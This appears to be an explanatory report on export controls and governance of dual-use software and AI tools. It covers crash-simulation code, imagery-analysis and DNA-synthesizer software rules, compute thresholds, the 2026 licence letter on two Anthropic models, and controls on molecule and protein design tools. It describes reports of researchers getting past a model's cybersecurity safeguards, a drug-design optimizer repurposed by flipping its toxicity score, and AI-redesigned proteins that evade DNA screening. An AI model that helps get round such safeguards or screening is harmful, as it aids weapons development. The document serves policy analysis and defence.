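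Larger figures have weaker support. *Auto Crash Safety*, a 2005 paper from the Council on Competitiveness, an American business group, says that companies had cut physical crash tests by about 85 per cent. Its source is a 2004 trade report about a supercomputer that IBM sold to General Motors, which is weak evidence for a whole industry. Livermore's 2012 profile of Hallquist credits the Council with finding that programs like DYNA3D save American industry about $14 billion a year by reducing crash tests. In the 2005 paper, however, $14 billion is the economic gain if future simulations of complete human bodies cut road deaths and injuries by a tenth. Livermore may have had another study in mind. Even so, at DuBois's rate, saving $14 billion a year would take about 5,600 Mondeo-sized projects running at once. Total savings of a few billion dollars, over several decades and many manufacturers,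 are much more plausible.

Simulation has also made small projects affordable. The Monitor reported that US Electricar, a small maker of electric cars, simulated five designs for a battery tray and then confirmed the last one in a real crash. The work took two weeks and about $25,000, instead of the usual six months and hundreds of thousands of dollars.

NAFEMS found that all major car makers still combine simulation with physical tests, and the Computer History Museum's *Car Crash Simulation* notes that safety ratings are based on crashing real cars. But Euro NCAP, which rates cars sold in Europe, has included simulations in one of its side-impact assessments since 2024, according to the software vendor Cadence.

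### What the open release may have cost

Neither Benson nor Livermore documents a foreign weapons programme that used DYNA3D, but this is only weak evidence that none did. Both were telling a success story, weapons laboratories rarely publish their methods, and Benson counts the 600 tapes without naming the recipients. Anyone could also copy a public-domain tape and pass it on. A licensing system like the one for the particle code MCNP would at least have produced a list of recipients, but it would have slowed the companies that made the program useful.

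The possible harm was mostly in conventional weapons. DYNA3D calculates how structures deform and break, which could help an engineer design a casing or armour, but it does not calculate a nuclear explosion. The first known foreign request came from France, which had tested nuclear weapons since 1960 and had experienced weapons designers.

How much a refusal would have delayed other countries depends on how hard the program was to write. Hallquist developed it alone until Benson joined him, and each had taken only one programming class, so a government with good engineers could probably have produced something similar. But Goudreau told the Monitor that without the military's push such a program would have taken another 10 to 20 years to appear. He had managed the work and had reason to rate it highly, but if he was right, secrecy in 1978 might have significantly delayed both other countries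 and car makers. The delay would not have been permanent, because Radioss was on sale by the early 1990s.

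## Export rules written for software and AI models

Livermore could choose how to release DYNA3D because its own staff had written the program. Private companies now write most dual-use software, so a government that wants to restrict a program has to describe it clearly enough for the seller to recognise it. Since 2020 the United States has described software by the task it performs, the machine it operates and the computation used to create it. In June 2026 it restricted two AI models by name.

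### Software that learns to spot trucks

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted a type of software that trains a neural network to find objects in aerial and satellite images. To find trucks, for example, an analyst marks some trucks and some other objects in satellite photographs. The software resizes, recolours and rotates the marked trucks so that they look alike, then trains the network on both sets of examples. The network then searches new photographs for the same pattern.

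The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) turned these steps into a legal definition. The software had to be "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, then the standard type of image-recognition program, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds (sets of measured points, such as a laser scanner produces). It also needed all four of these features:

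1. a "graphical user interface" for marking examples of an object;
2. "scale, color, and rotational normalization" of the positive examples;
3. training of the network on the positive and negative examples;
4. detection of the object in other images by matching its "rotational pattern".

This is a function-defined control, a rule based only on what a tool does. Exporters needed a licence to send the software to any country except Canada, however fast or accurate it was.

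A product had to have every feature in the definition, so many similar products fell outside the rule. Flicker, Dayanim and Hutchison (2020) pointed out in *New Export Regulations on AI Software Could Signal Narrow Approach* that "specially designed" excluded software that could do the work but was not developed for that purpose. Wolf, Emme and Monjay (2020) noted in *A Look At New Limits On Geospatial Imagery Software Exports* that the rule did not cover services, equipment or technical know-how. The table applies the definition to some typical products.

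| Product | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst's program with all four features | Yes | Meets the whole definition |
| The same program without the on-screen marking tool | No | Lacks the first feature |
| General toolkit for training neural networks | No | Not developed for geospatial imagery |
| Network already trained to find trucks, sold alone | Probably not | Trains nothing |
| Company that analyses customers' images on its own computers | No | Sells a service |

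Sellers classified their own products and could ask the Commerce Department for a ruling. ArentFox Schiff warned in *US Issues First Unilateral Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software* (2020) that a ruling might take a long time, and asked how many layers make a network "deep". Wolf and colleagues listed possible readings of "geospatial" that ranged from satellite pictures alone to rooftop security cameras and phone videos with location data. SPIE, the professional society for optics, objected in *Export Control on Artificial Intelligence Software May Have Unintended Consequences* (2020) that the wording could cover software for road mapping and for helping vehicles find their position. It thought officials had probably meant only aerial images.

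The licence requirement also applied inside the United States. According to Wolf and colleagues, a company needed a licence to show the source code to a foreign employee on a work visa, even if that employee had written it. Still, the South China Morning Post (2020) reported that the industry was likely to welcome the rule because it had feared a much wider crackdown. In 2018 the Bureau had asked for comments on controlling 14 broad categories of emerging technology, including AI as a whole.

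Officials had put the software in a temporary category, created in 2012, for unlisted items that might give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage. An entry lapses after a year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security may extend it twice if the government has proposed the same control to an international body. After that, the Bureau may extend it only if the under secretary publishes a finding that national security or foreign policy requires it. The government took its proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time to consider the proposal in 2021. The Bureau's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control to 6 January 2023.

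In June 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774* still showed that expiry date, with no amendment after January 2022. The control has therefore almost certainly lapsed, which would leave the software under the rules for ordinary unlisted goods. The mapping company Esri (2025) classifies its deep-learning tools as unlisted, citing Commerce Department rulings, but its list is too recent to show how officials treated such tools while the control was in force. The 2022 extension gave the delay at Wassenaar as its reason and did not describe anything the control had prevented.

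### Software that runs a DNA machine

A nucleic acid synthesizer builds strands of DNA or RNA from a sequence stored on a computer. Laboratories use these machines for ordinary research, but a weapons programme could misuse them, so American export rules already restricted certain models. In October 2021 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the restriction to their software. Its *Commerce Control List* (2021) covers software that is designed for the listed machines and can design and build working genetic elements from digital sequence data.

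The control came from the Australia Group, through which 42 countries and the European Union coordinate export controls on items useful for chemical and biological weapons (JD Supra, 2021). Its members agreed on the control in May 2021 and made the decision final that August. Sidley's *New BIS Controls Added for Biotech Software Could Trigger CFIUS Filing* (2021) notes that the United States had already proposed the control in 2020. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2021) counted four earlier rules since 2018, covering 37 emerging technologies, and said that all but one, presumably the imagery rule, had gone through international bodies.

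A seller can apply the two conditions without much guesswork. For example, a program that only keeps a synthesizer's maintenance records is designed for a listed machine but cannot design or build anything, so the rule does not cover it. The first condition also links the software to a machine that is itself on the list. A buyer who obtained the program without a licence would still need that machine, which customs officers can intercept. The rule also covers the know-how for developing the software, which, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software* (2021), includes private algorithms and design specifications.

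The rule also covers fewer programs because it requires a connection to a machine. A program that proposes genetic sequences but does not run a synthesizer appears to fail the first condition, however good its proposals are. Most biological design tools are of this kind.

### Model weights above a compute threshold

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models, meaning models whose developers keep the weights private, if training had taken at least 10^26 arithmetic operations. Models with published weights were exempt, and so were closed models less powerful than the best published one.

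The number 10^26 is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a rule applies. An Nvidia H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, reaching the threshold takes:

10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

That is 25,000 chips running for 116 days. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which would need almost four years at the same rate per chip. A developer would hardly overlook a project that large, so it would have known whether the rule applied.

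The same arithmetic gives a very different answer for a narrow model. Suppose an image network needs 8 billion operations to process one picture and three times as many to train on it. Training on a million pictures, 90 times each, takes about 2 × 10^18 operations, or an hour and a half on one H100. The threshold is nearly 50 million times higher, so a network trained to find trucks would fall far below it.

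Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, had made this objection to the same figure in a 2023 executive order, which used it to decide which developers must report to the government. They argued that such thresholds miss narrow models built for a military purpose, which can outperform a general model at their one task. Their examples of AI used for military targeting include Lavender, a system used in Gaza that is not a general-purpose model. They also argued that computation is a poor guide to ability, because developers had copied the abilities of large models with much less computation. This weakens a threshold meant to sort general models by danger but doesn't make it useless, since a developer that wants the strongest possible model still has reason to use more computation.

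The rule controlled a model's weights but not its use, so a foreign customer could still send questions to a model running on an American computer. In May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were to begin, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The November 2026 rule on rented chips formally cancelled it. No developer ever had to apply for a licence for its weights, so there is no record of how the threshold would have worked.

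### A letter to one company

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are general-purpose models from the American company Anthropic, used for writing, programming, research and other tasks. Neither was built as a weapon-design or hacking tool. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that limited some cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed and went to fewer customers.

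On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could have access to either model. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the government uses to tell a company privately that it needs a licence no published rule requires. According to press reports, an American company had warned officials that researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to find unknown software flaws and write code to attack them. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence for the government's position.

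Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a separate rule lets the Bureau require a licence where goods might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

The law firm found both grounds unusual. The intelligence rule applies to particular countries, but the letter covered every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons. The Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. The letter also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export. The Bureau had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no code or know-how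 was transferred, and Congress was considering a bill to give the Bureau power over remote use. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the letter exceeded the government's authority.

Anthropic had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it shut both models down for everyone, though its older models stayed available. Account records include a payment card and perhaps an address, but not the citizenship of each person who uses the account. Many requests also come from other companies' software that uses the model. Citizenship checks are feasible for the particle code MCNP because it has far fewer users.

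A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This managed access favoured the version with fewer safeguards, presumably because the government found it easier to vouch for a short list of known organisations than for safeguards that had to hold against the whole public.

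On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, but the government kept the right to bring it back. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic had promised to look for security risks and report them, to work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and to disclose malicious use. Officials had also decided that Mythos 5 had "appropriate safeguards" before they allowed the partial return on 26 June. The reported promises cover monitoring and cooperation, and none is a technical standard that another developer could test a model against.

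In July, the Bureau's Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the letter, because such letters don't need the review that licence applications get. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the decision to the government's assessment of the risk and declined to confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. Since the assessment is not public, outsiders can't judge whether a flaw in Fable 5 justified the shutdown or whether anything had changed by 30 June. GAO faced the same difficulty with the 2,000 MTOPS threshold.

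The letter's one advantage was that it took effect within a day, while a rule with a public comment period can take months. The temporary category that the Bureau used for imagery software also takes effect immediately, but its definition is published. Mayer Brown suggested that the Bureau could use this category for AI models once officials had identified the technical features that worried them.

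Woodward and Rogoyski (2026, *Sovereign by necessity*) consider general-purpose models hard to control with conventional export rules. They stress the harm to allies, whose businesses and governments lost access to the models without warning. They also describe a British and American assessment of Kimi K3, a model whose Chinese developer planned to publish its weights in July 2026. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded six or seven times in ten. Requiring a licence for the closed models therefore still restricted access to greater capability that month, though Woodward and Rogoyski think the gap is narrowing.

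### What the seller has to know

| Rule | What triggers it | Who can tell whether an item is covered | Designing around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagery software, 2020 | A stated purpose and four features | The seller, with doubt about several terms | Easy: drop one feature |
| Synthesizer software, 2021 | Design for a listed machine, and ability to design and build genetic elements | The seller, from the machine and the program's functions | Hard for software that runs the machine |
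| Model weights, 2025 | Closed weights and at least 10^26 training operations | The developer, from its training records | Possible: train with less, publish the weights, or sell access only |
| Letter of June 2026 | The names of two models and the user's nationality | Only the company that got the letter | Nothing to design around; other models were free |

To check a seller's answer about the imagery software, officials can open the program and look for the four features. They can't work out from a file of weights how much computation produced it, so they would have to rely on records from the developer or from the cloud company that rented out the chips. When a letter names two models, there is nothing to check about the product, so enforcement depends entirely on checking people.

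The imagery rule was easy to avoid because it was precise. Each condition that spares a harmless product is also one that a seller can choose not to meet. The rule applied only to software with an on-screen marking tool, so a seller could avoid it by moving that tool into a separate program. Without that requirement, the rule would have caught such a seller, but also many scripts that researchers and farmers use on aerial photographs.

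### The case for naming functions, and the case against

Rules that define software by its function avoid the problem that made the computer thresholds unworkable, because faster chips don't give a spreadsheet the ability to find trucks in images. Such rules can also cover narrow tools that need little computation, which chip and compute thresholds can't. They can do this without restricting the rest of the software industry, and the imagery rule mostly succeeded in that.

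Export rules that name a method along with the task can go out of date. The 2020 rule on software for analysing aerial images specified convolutional networks. Before the end of that year, researchers at Google had shown that a different design, the vision transformer, could match them at recognising images. A seller who switched to it would have had a good argument that the rule no longer applied, even though the software did the same job. A rule covering any "software that learns to find objects in aerial images" would have lasted longer, but it would also have covered far more people.

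Officials also have to know which function worries them before they can write a rule for it. They knew this for DNA synthesizers, because they had already listed the machines, but the June 2026 letter suggests that they did not know it for general models. Mayer Brown thought the government might have been trying to restrict one ability, finding and exploiting software flaws, without claiming authority over AI models in general. But the order restricted every use of both models, and more than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that this hindered defensive work.

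Foreign supply weakens rules defined by function as much as it weakened the computer thresholds. SPIE saw evidence that countries outside Wassenaar might already have imagery software better than the software the rule described. Lewis, in *H200*, cites encryption software, whose export the United States restricted until 1999. In his account, foreign companies were displacing American ones until the government lifted the restrictions, after which American companies came to dominate. He also lists the computer thresholds, satellites and drones as export-control failures, and he expected the AI Diffusion Rule to fail too. He chose these cases to make an argument, but he acknowledges a few successes, such as designs for parts of military jet engines, where the controls concentrated on manufacturing know-how, which is harder to copy than a program.

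A rule that defines software by its function also leaves the user to choose the target, as with the bracket optimizer. The imagery rule applied to software for finding any "object of interest", and gave vehicles and houses as examples. A relief agency looking for flooded houses and an army looking for trucks would have needed the same licence for the same program, and regulators could have distinguished them only by reviewing the buyer.

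General-purpose models make the wording of such rules matter more. A model that programs well can, on request, write software to train an image network, although nobody designed it for that. A rule for software "specially designed" for a task does not cover the model, so a user can get the restricted function from an unrestricted product. Changing the wording to "capable of" the task would cover that model and every other that programs equally well, and regulators would be back to deciding who may use them. The synthesizer rule avoids this problem because it covers only software that can build genetic elements and is designed for a particular machine. Few other functions are tied to a machine that officials have already listed.

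## AI tools that design molecules and proteins

In 2022 Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases, published an experiment on its own software. A Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons had asked the company to speak about how people might misuse AI for drug discovery. To find out, Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, and Sean Ekins, the chief executive, decided to try misusing the company's software themselves.

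### A change of sign

The company's program, MegaSyn, is a narrow optimizer for molecules. It proposes candidates, predicts how each would act in the body, and gives each a score. The score normally counts toxicity against a candidate, because the company wants safe drugs. For the experiment the researchers made the program reward toxicity instead, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), from the university of one of Urbina's co-authors. In its simplest form, the change is one sign:

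normal score = predicted effect − predicted toxicity

altered score = predicted effect + predicted toxicity

Suppose, for illustration, that two candidates have the same predicted effect, 0.7, but predicted toxicities of 0.1 and 0.9. The normal scores are 0.6 and −0.2, so the program keeps the first. The altered scores are 0.8 and 1.6, so it keeps the second. The program proposes and scores candidates as before, and needs about as much computation. As with the shelf brackets, the two searches could achieve exactly the same number of bits.

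The researchers ran the altered program overnight on a 2015 Mac, and in under six hours it listed about 40,000 substances that met their scoring threshold, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, and many were new molecules that the program rated as more toxic than their reference nerve agent. Urbina said the work "wasn't any different from something we had done before". Even at a trillion operations a second, a generous estimate, the Mac did only about 2 × 10^16 operations in six hours, which one modern AI chip can do in under a minute.

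Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, and Urbina and Ekins did not use the computer to narrow down the list. The university's summary calls all 40,000 "highly toxic", but that was the program's prediction. A search for high scores also tends to collect cases where the prediction is wrong, just as a bracket search finds shapes that are strong only in the simulation. The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the score tracked real toxicity, since the researchers had not given the program the exact structure of their reference agent. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of cancer drug design, rightly concludes that the experiment showed how easily someone can redirect such a search but left open how toxic any particular molecule would be.

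Outside experts disagreed about the implications. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly failed at things that looked possible in theory. She thought new regulation could be premature. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University answered that a quick supply of candidates could still speed up a weapons programme. Much depends on whether such a programme lacks candidates. Anyone who wanted a design could already choose a known agent, and the hard part, as with nuclear weapons, may be production. But chemicals are probably easier to obtain than enriched uranium. Urbina and his co-authors pointed out that many companies make chemicals to order, with few checks.

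Governments and developers have proposed or tried five kinds of control on tools like this one and on biological design tools.

| Control | What it acts on | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The size of the training run | The American rule for biological models ended in January 2025 |
| Data exclusion | What the model learns from | Voluntary |
| Managed access | Who uses the tool | Voluntary |
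| Target refusal | What the user asks for | Voluntary |
| DNA-order screening | The step from a computer file to physical DNA | Compulsory for federally funded American researchers, in stages; otherwise mostly voluntary |

### The 10^23 line

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of certain AI models to report their security measures and safety tests to the government. The threshold for most models was 10^26 training operations. *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, explains that the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". The order did not forbid anything at either level. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office, in January 2025 (Caputo, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*,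 2025).

At the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100, 100 chips perform 10^23 operations in 29 days. The table compares that line with some well-known models. The figures for AlphaFold, ESM3 and Evo 2 are rough and partly based on Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*, which reports that Evo 2 used about twice as much computation as ESM3 and 150 times as much as AlphaFold.

| Model | What it does | Training operations | Compared with 10^23 |
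|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Predicts protein structures | About 10^22 | A tenth |
| ESM-2, largest version | Learns patterns in protein sequences | 10^22 or somewhat more | Below |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Models and proposes proteins | About 6 × 10^23 | 6 times |
| ESM3 | Models and proposes proteins | About 10^24 | 10 times |
| Evo 2 | Models and proposes DNA sequences | About 2 × 10^24 | 20 times |

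Epoch AI compared models with the new order's reporting threshold and singled out xTrimoPGLM-100B as exceeding it. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap built that model, so an American reporting requirement could hardly have applied to them. The American models ESM3 and Evo 2 would also have exceeded the threshold, but Evo 2 came out after the order was revoked.

The threshold also missed much of what biologists use. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a 2026 survey, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Developers had made 253 of them by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular task. ESM-2 was the most common starting point, with 58 descendants. Fine-tuning needs a small fraction of the original computation, so a developer could specialise a model that was below the threshold and stay below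 it. Reported training runs in the survey ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, and the smallest would take one modern chip a few minutes.

The reporting requirement also had a gap for large models. A developer whose training data were mostly ordinary text did not have to report a model until its training reached 10^26 operations, even if the data included a great deal of biology. Epoch AI calculated that a general model trained with 10^25 operations could include all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences as a minority of its training data. Galactica, a scientific language model from 2022, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included protein databases, and it would probably not have counted as biological.

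*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), one of the fullest cases for governing AI through chips, acknowledges that narrow models with dangerous abilities but little need for computation are a limit of its approach. It recommends leaving small-scale computing out of such rules, partly to protect privacy, and using other measures for specialised models. The chip rules also leave small-scale computing uncontrolled. A Chinese company can still rent 700 H100s without a licence, enough in theory to train a model the size of Evo 2 in under three months.

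The best argument for a biological threshold is that it requires little of developers, who can easily tell whether it applies to them. Reporting 20 large models a year takes almost no effort, and those models are the most likely starting points for later fine-tuning. The threshold also would not have gone out of date as fast as the computer thresholds did. Epoch AI's early figures showed training computation for biological models growing eight- to tenfold a year, but *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov) found that the rapid growth ended around 2021. The 10^23 line was a defensible way to notice large new models, but it did not measure danger. In the 2026 survey, Epoch AI concluded that progress in biological AI depends more on the amount and quality of data than on computation, and it suspected that computation matters even less for misuse.

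The European Union's AI Act also uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The largest biological models are below that level, and most are too specialised to count as general-purpose.

### Leaving data out

If data matter more than computation, a developer can try to make a model safer by choosing its training data. The Arc Institute, a research institute in California, did this with Evo 2. The institute trained the model on genomes from a vast range of living things but left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as humans, other animals and plants.

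The exclusion worked in the sense that Evo 2 performs poorly on the viruses excluded from its training data. On some tasks involving them, it does no better than chance, according to ScienceBlog. This is unusually clear evidence for a safeguard, because the developers could test the same model on permitted and excluded material. However, the exclusion makes the model equally unhelpful to someone designing a vaccine against those viruses.

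The main objection is that others can undo the exclusion. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* reports that the team released the model's parameters, code and full training set. Epoch AI notes that anyone with a model's weights can restore a missing ability by fine-tuning it on the missing kind of data. Arc Institute's *Evo 2* reports that by the first anniversary, people had downloaded the model more than 88,000 times from one site and more than 100,000 times from another. Many of those downloads will be repeats or automated, but no developer could recall that many copies.

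Restoring an ability still takes skill, computing power and suitable data. How much protection this gives depends largely on the data, and many of the relevant sequences are public. Scientists published the smallpox genome decades ago, for example. In nuclear weapons design, by contrast, a few governments hold the test results and have mostly kept them secret.

Some biosecurity researchers therefore want to control new data. One proposal sorts pathogen data into five levels by how much each would add to a dangerous model, with stricter handling at each level. Measurements that link a sequence to what it does are scarcer than the sequences themselves, so restricting the most sensitive measurements could matter even though the genomes are public. BlueDot Impact's *Build biological data access controls* supports the idea and says it could gain meaningful time, but adds that nobody is doing the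 empirical work to confirm this. Researchers would need to compare models trained with and without the sensitive data and see how soon the second group caught up. Without such a comparison, the case for restricting data rests on Evo 2 and a plausible argument.

### Checking the users

A developer who keeps a model on its own computers can decide who uses it and can withdraw permission later. The nuclear code MCNP has long had a system of approved users. For biological tools, the most detailed plan is *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that also works on biological risks. The framework grades tools by risk, sets out what makes a user legitimate, and describes how to verify that. Harmless tools would stay open, and the checks would tighten as the risk rises. CEPI, an international fund for vaccine development,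 says it plans a similar tiered system for the data and tools in its pandemic preparedness platform.

In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a three-tier scheme modeled on the rules that require banks to know their customers and watch for signs of money laundering. Research institutions vouch for their own scientists at the first tier, and the tool's developer continues to monitor how people use it after giving them access. The authors prefer this to inspecting each request because nobody can reliably predict what a new biological sequence will do.

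Managed access is rare so far, because researchers in this field have usually shared their work freely. In Epoch AI's survey, only 3.8 per cent of models were available solely through an interface that the developer controls. About 58 per cent came with public code for running them, and 23 per cent with public weights. Universities produce most of the models, and a university group has neither the staff nor the income to check users for years. *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023) warned that rules written for large language models would fit these tools badly, because they need less computation and their developers often publish them.

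It is hard to say how well user checks work, because nobody has published figures on how many users biological tools have refused or how much misuse the checks have caught. The most serious objection is that a person's affiliation is weak evidence of their intentions. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, and he would have passed any check on employment. The continued monitoring that Feldman and colleagues describe is a partial answer, since it could detect unusual activity by a trusted user. A record of users also helps investigators afterwards, as the MCNP records have. Neither measure works against someone who downloads an open tool that does the same job, so managed access makes most sense for the few models that have no open equivalent.

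Epoch AI applied the principle to its own survey by publishing the database of models without the column on safeguards, which it shares only with people who have a legitimate interest.

### Refusing a target

A tool could also accept all users but refuse requests for certain design targets. After the 2022 experiment, Ekins suggested a similar control, in which outsiders would reach the software only through an interface that limited results to molecules with low predicted toxicity and capped the number each user could receive.

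Among the leading language models that have safeguards, 95 per cent check users' requests or the model's answers, but specialised biological models almost never do. The percentages in Epoch AI's survey are consistent with only 17 of well over a thousand specialised models having any safeguard. Six of them had filtered their training data, 11 had received further training to make them safer, and one filtered requests. That single case provides no useful evidence on how well refusal works in biological design tools.

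Filters will probably struggle to recognise harmful targets, because harm is often not visible in the target. The nerve agent in the 2022 experiment acts on the same protein as some drugs for Alzheimer's disease, and the company had earlier used MegaSyn to look for such drugs. A filter that blocked the protein would have blocked those drugs too. Similarly, a filter that blocked molecules that kill cells would block many cancer drugs. Feldman and colleagues argue that keyword filters, output checks and refusals are all unsuited to biology, because each needs a prediction of function that biologists cannot yet make.

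Models can predict toxicity, at least roughly, and drug companies depend on them. That makes refusal more promising for chemical tools than for protein tools. But the toxicity predictor that makes drug design safer is also what the researchers reversed. A company could withhold it, but then outsiders' drug searches would no longer steer away from poisons.

Refusal also requires that the operator can see the target. Someone running the program on a private computer can edit the score and delete any refusal written into open code. On a hosted service, the operator sees the requests, so a filter can stop careless and impulsive users, and a refused request can prompt a closer look at the account. This suggests combining refusal with managed access, since neither does much for a tool that anyone can download.

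### Screening DNA orders

A protein design is only information until someone makes the DNA that encodes it. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, and others make their own with a benchtop machine. The company screens an order by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking the customer, then fills, delays or refuses it. The screening is the same whether the sequence came from a large model, a small one or a textbook.

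Many of the largest DNA suppliers have screened orders voluntarily for years. Biden's order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) asked officials to write a screening framework and told agencies that fund life-science research to make their grantees buy from suppliers that followed it. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped the resulting framework and promised a stronger one, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined biosecurity experts in an open letter asking for mandatory screening. ChinaTalk notes that the burden would fall on DNA companies rather than AI companies, but *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) reports that the DNA industry also supports legal requirements.

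The replacement came on 5 November 2026. This national policy requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in *Science*, says the policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford University, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

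Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also welcomed the policy but listed its gaps. It covers only sequences of at least 50 bases (the units of DNA), and a buyer might split an order among several suppliers so that none saw all of it. This resembles the problem of clusters but is probably easier to solve, because suppliers could share records of suspicious orders.

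The policy also covers only people who receive federal money. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the system to everyone and already has draft legislation for doing so. A bill by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require the government to act on screening, and the House has a narrower bill. Esvelt hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen every customer, which would make it harder for a skilled person acting alone to get DNA for an attack.

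Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the rule applies to new benchtop DNA synthesizers but not to the many already in laboratories, which manufacturers may offer to buy back but do not have to. The American export licence for synthesizer software does little about machines that are already installed. Gronvall added that biologists have many ways to alter DNA without ordering any. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has to enforce the policy, has not received an adequate budget to do so.

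Foreign supply matters here, as it did for computers. China has about 34 per cent of the world's DNA suppliers by ChinaTalk's count, and a customer refused by an American company could order elsewhere. Hopkins describes parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand. She also expects foreign companies that want American customers to adopt American screening without a treaty. That may be true of the large suppliers, but a small supplier with no American customers has less reason to screen, and a determined buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't.

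AI design tools make screening harder because screening usually looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, and a tool can design a protein that does a similar job with a quite different sequence. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening programs could not reliably recognise such redesigned sequences. Before publishing, they worked with the makers of the programs to fix the weakness, which greatly improved detection but did not make it perfect. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed designs would have worked.

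American policy has moved in the same direction. From 13 October 2026, a federal standard was to ask suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a list. Less than two weeks before that date, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the promised guidance had not appeared. Predicting function from sequence is still unreliable, so suppliers that try to judge function face the same problem that Feldman and colleagues described for AI tools. NTI has proposed that design tools attach a note to each new sequence stating its intended function. This would help suppliers deal with honest customers and leave them more time for the rest, but a dishonest customer could delete or change the note.

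Even so, screening has the strongest case of the five controls. It does not depend on cooperation from the design software's developers, and it takes place when someone has to hand over a physical product. It is also the only one that a government now requires of users. In a 2024 statement, scientists who design proteins with AI had already committed to buying DNA only from companies that screen.

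Screening would have made no difference to the 2022 experiment, however, because its molecules were chemicals, not proteins. No comparable national system checks orders for custom chemicals. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids making any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list, but inspections and trade controls work mostly from lists of named substances. A new molecule would not be listed, though some of its ingredients might be.

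### Whether size matters

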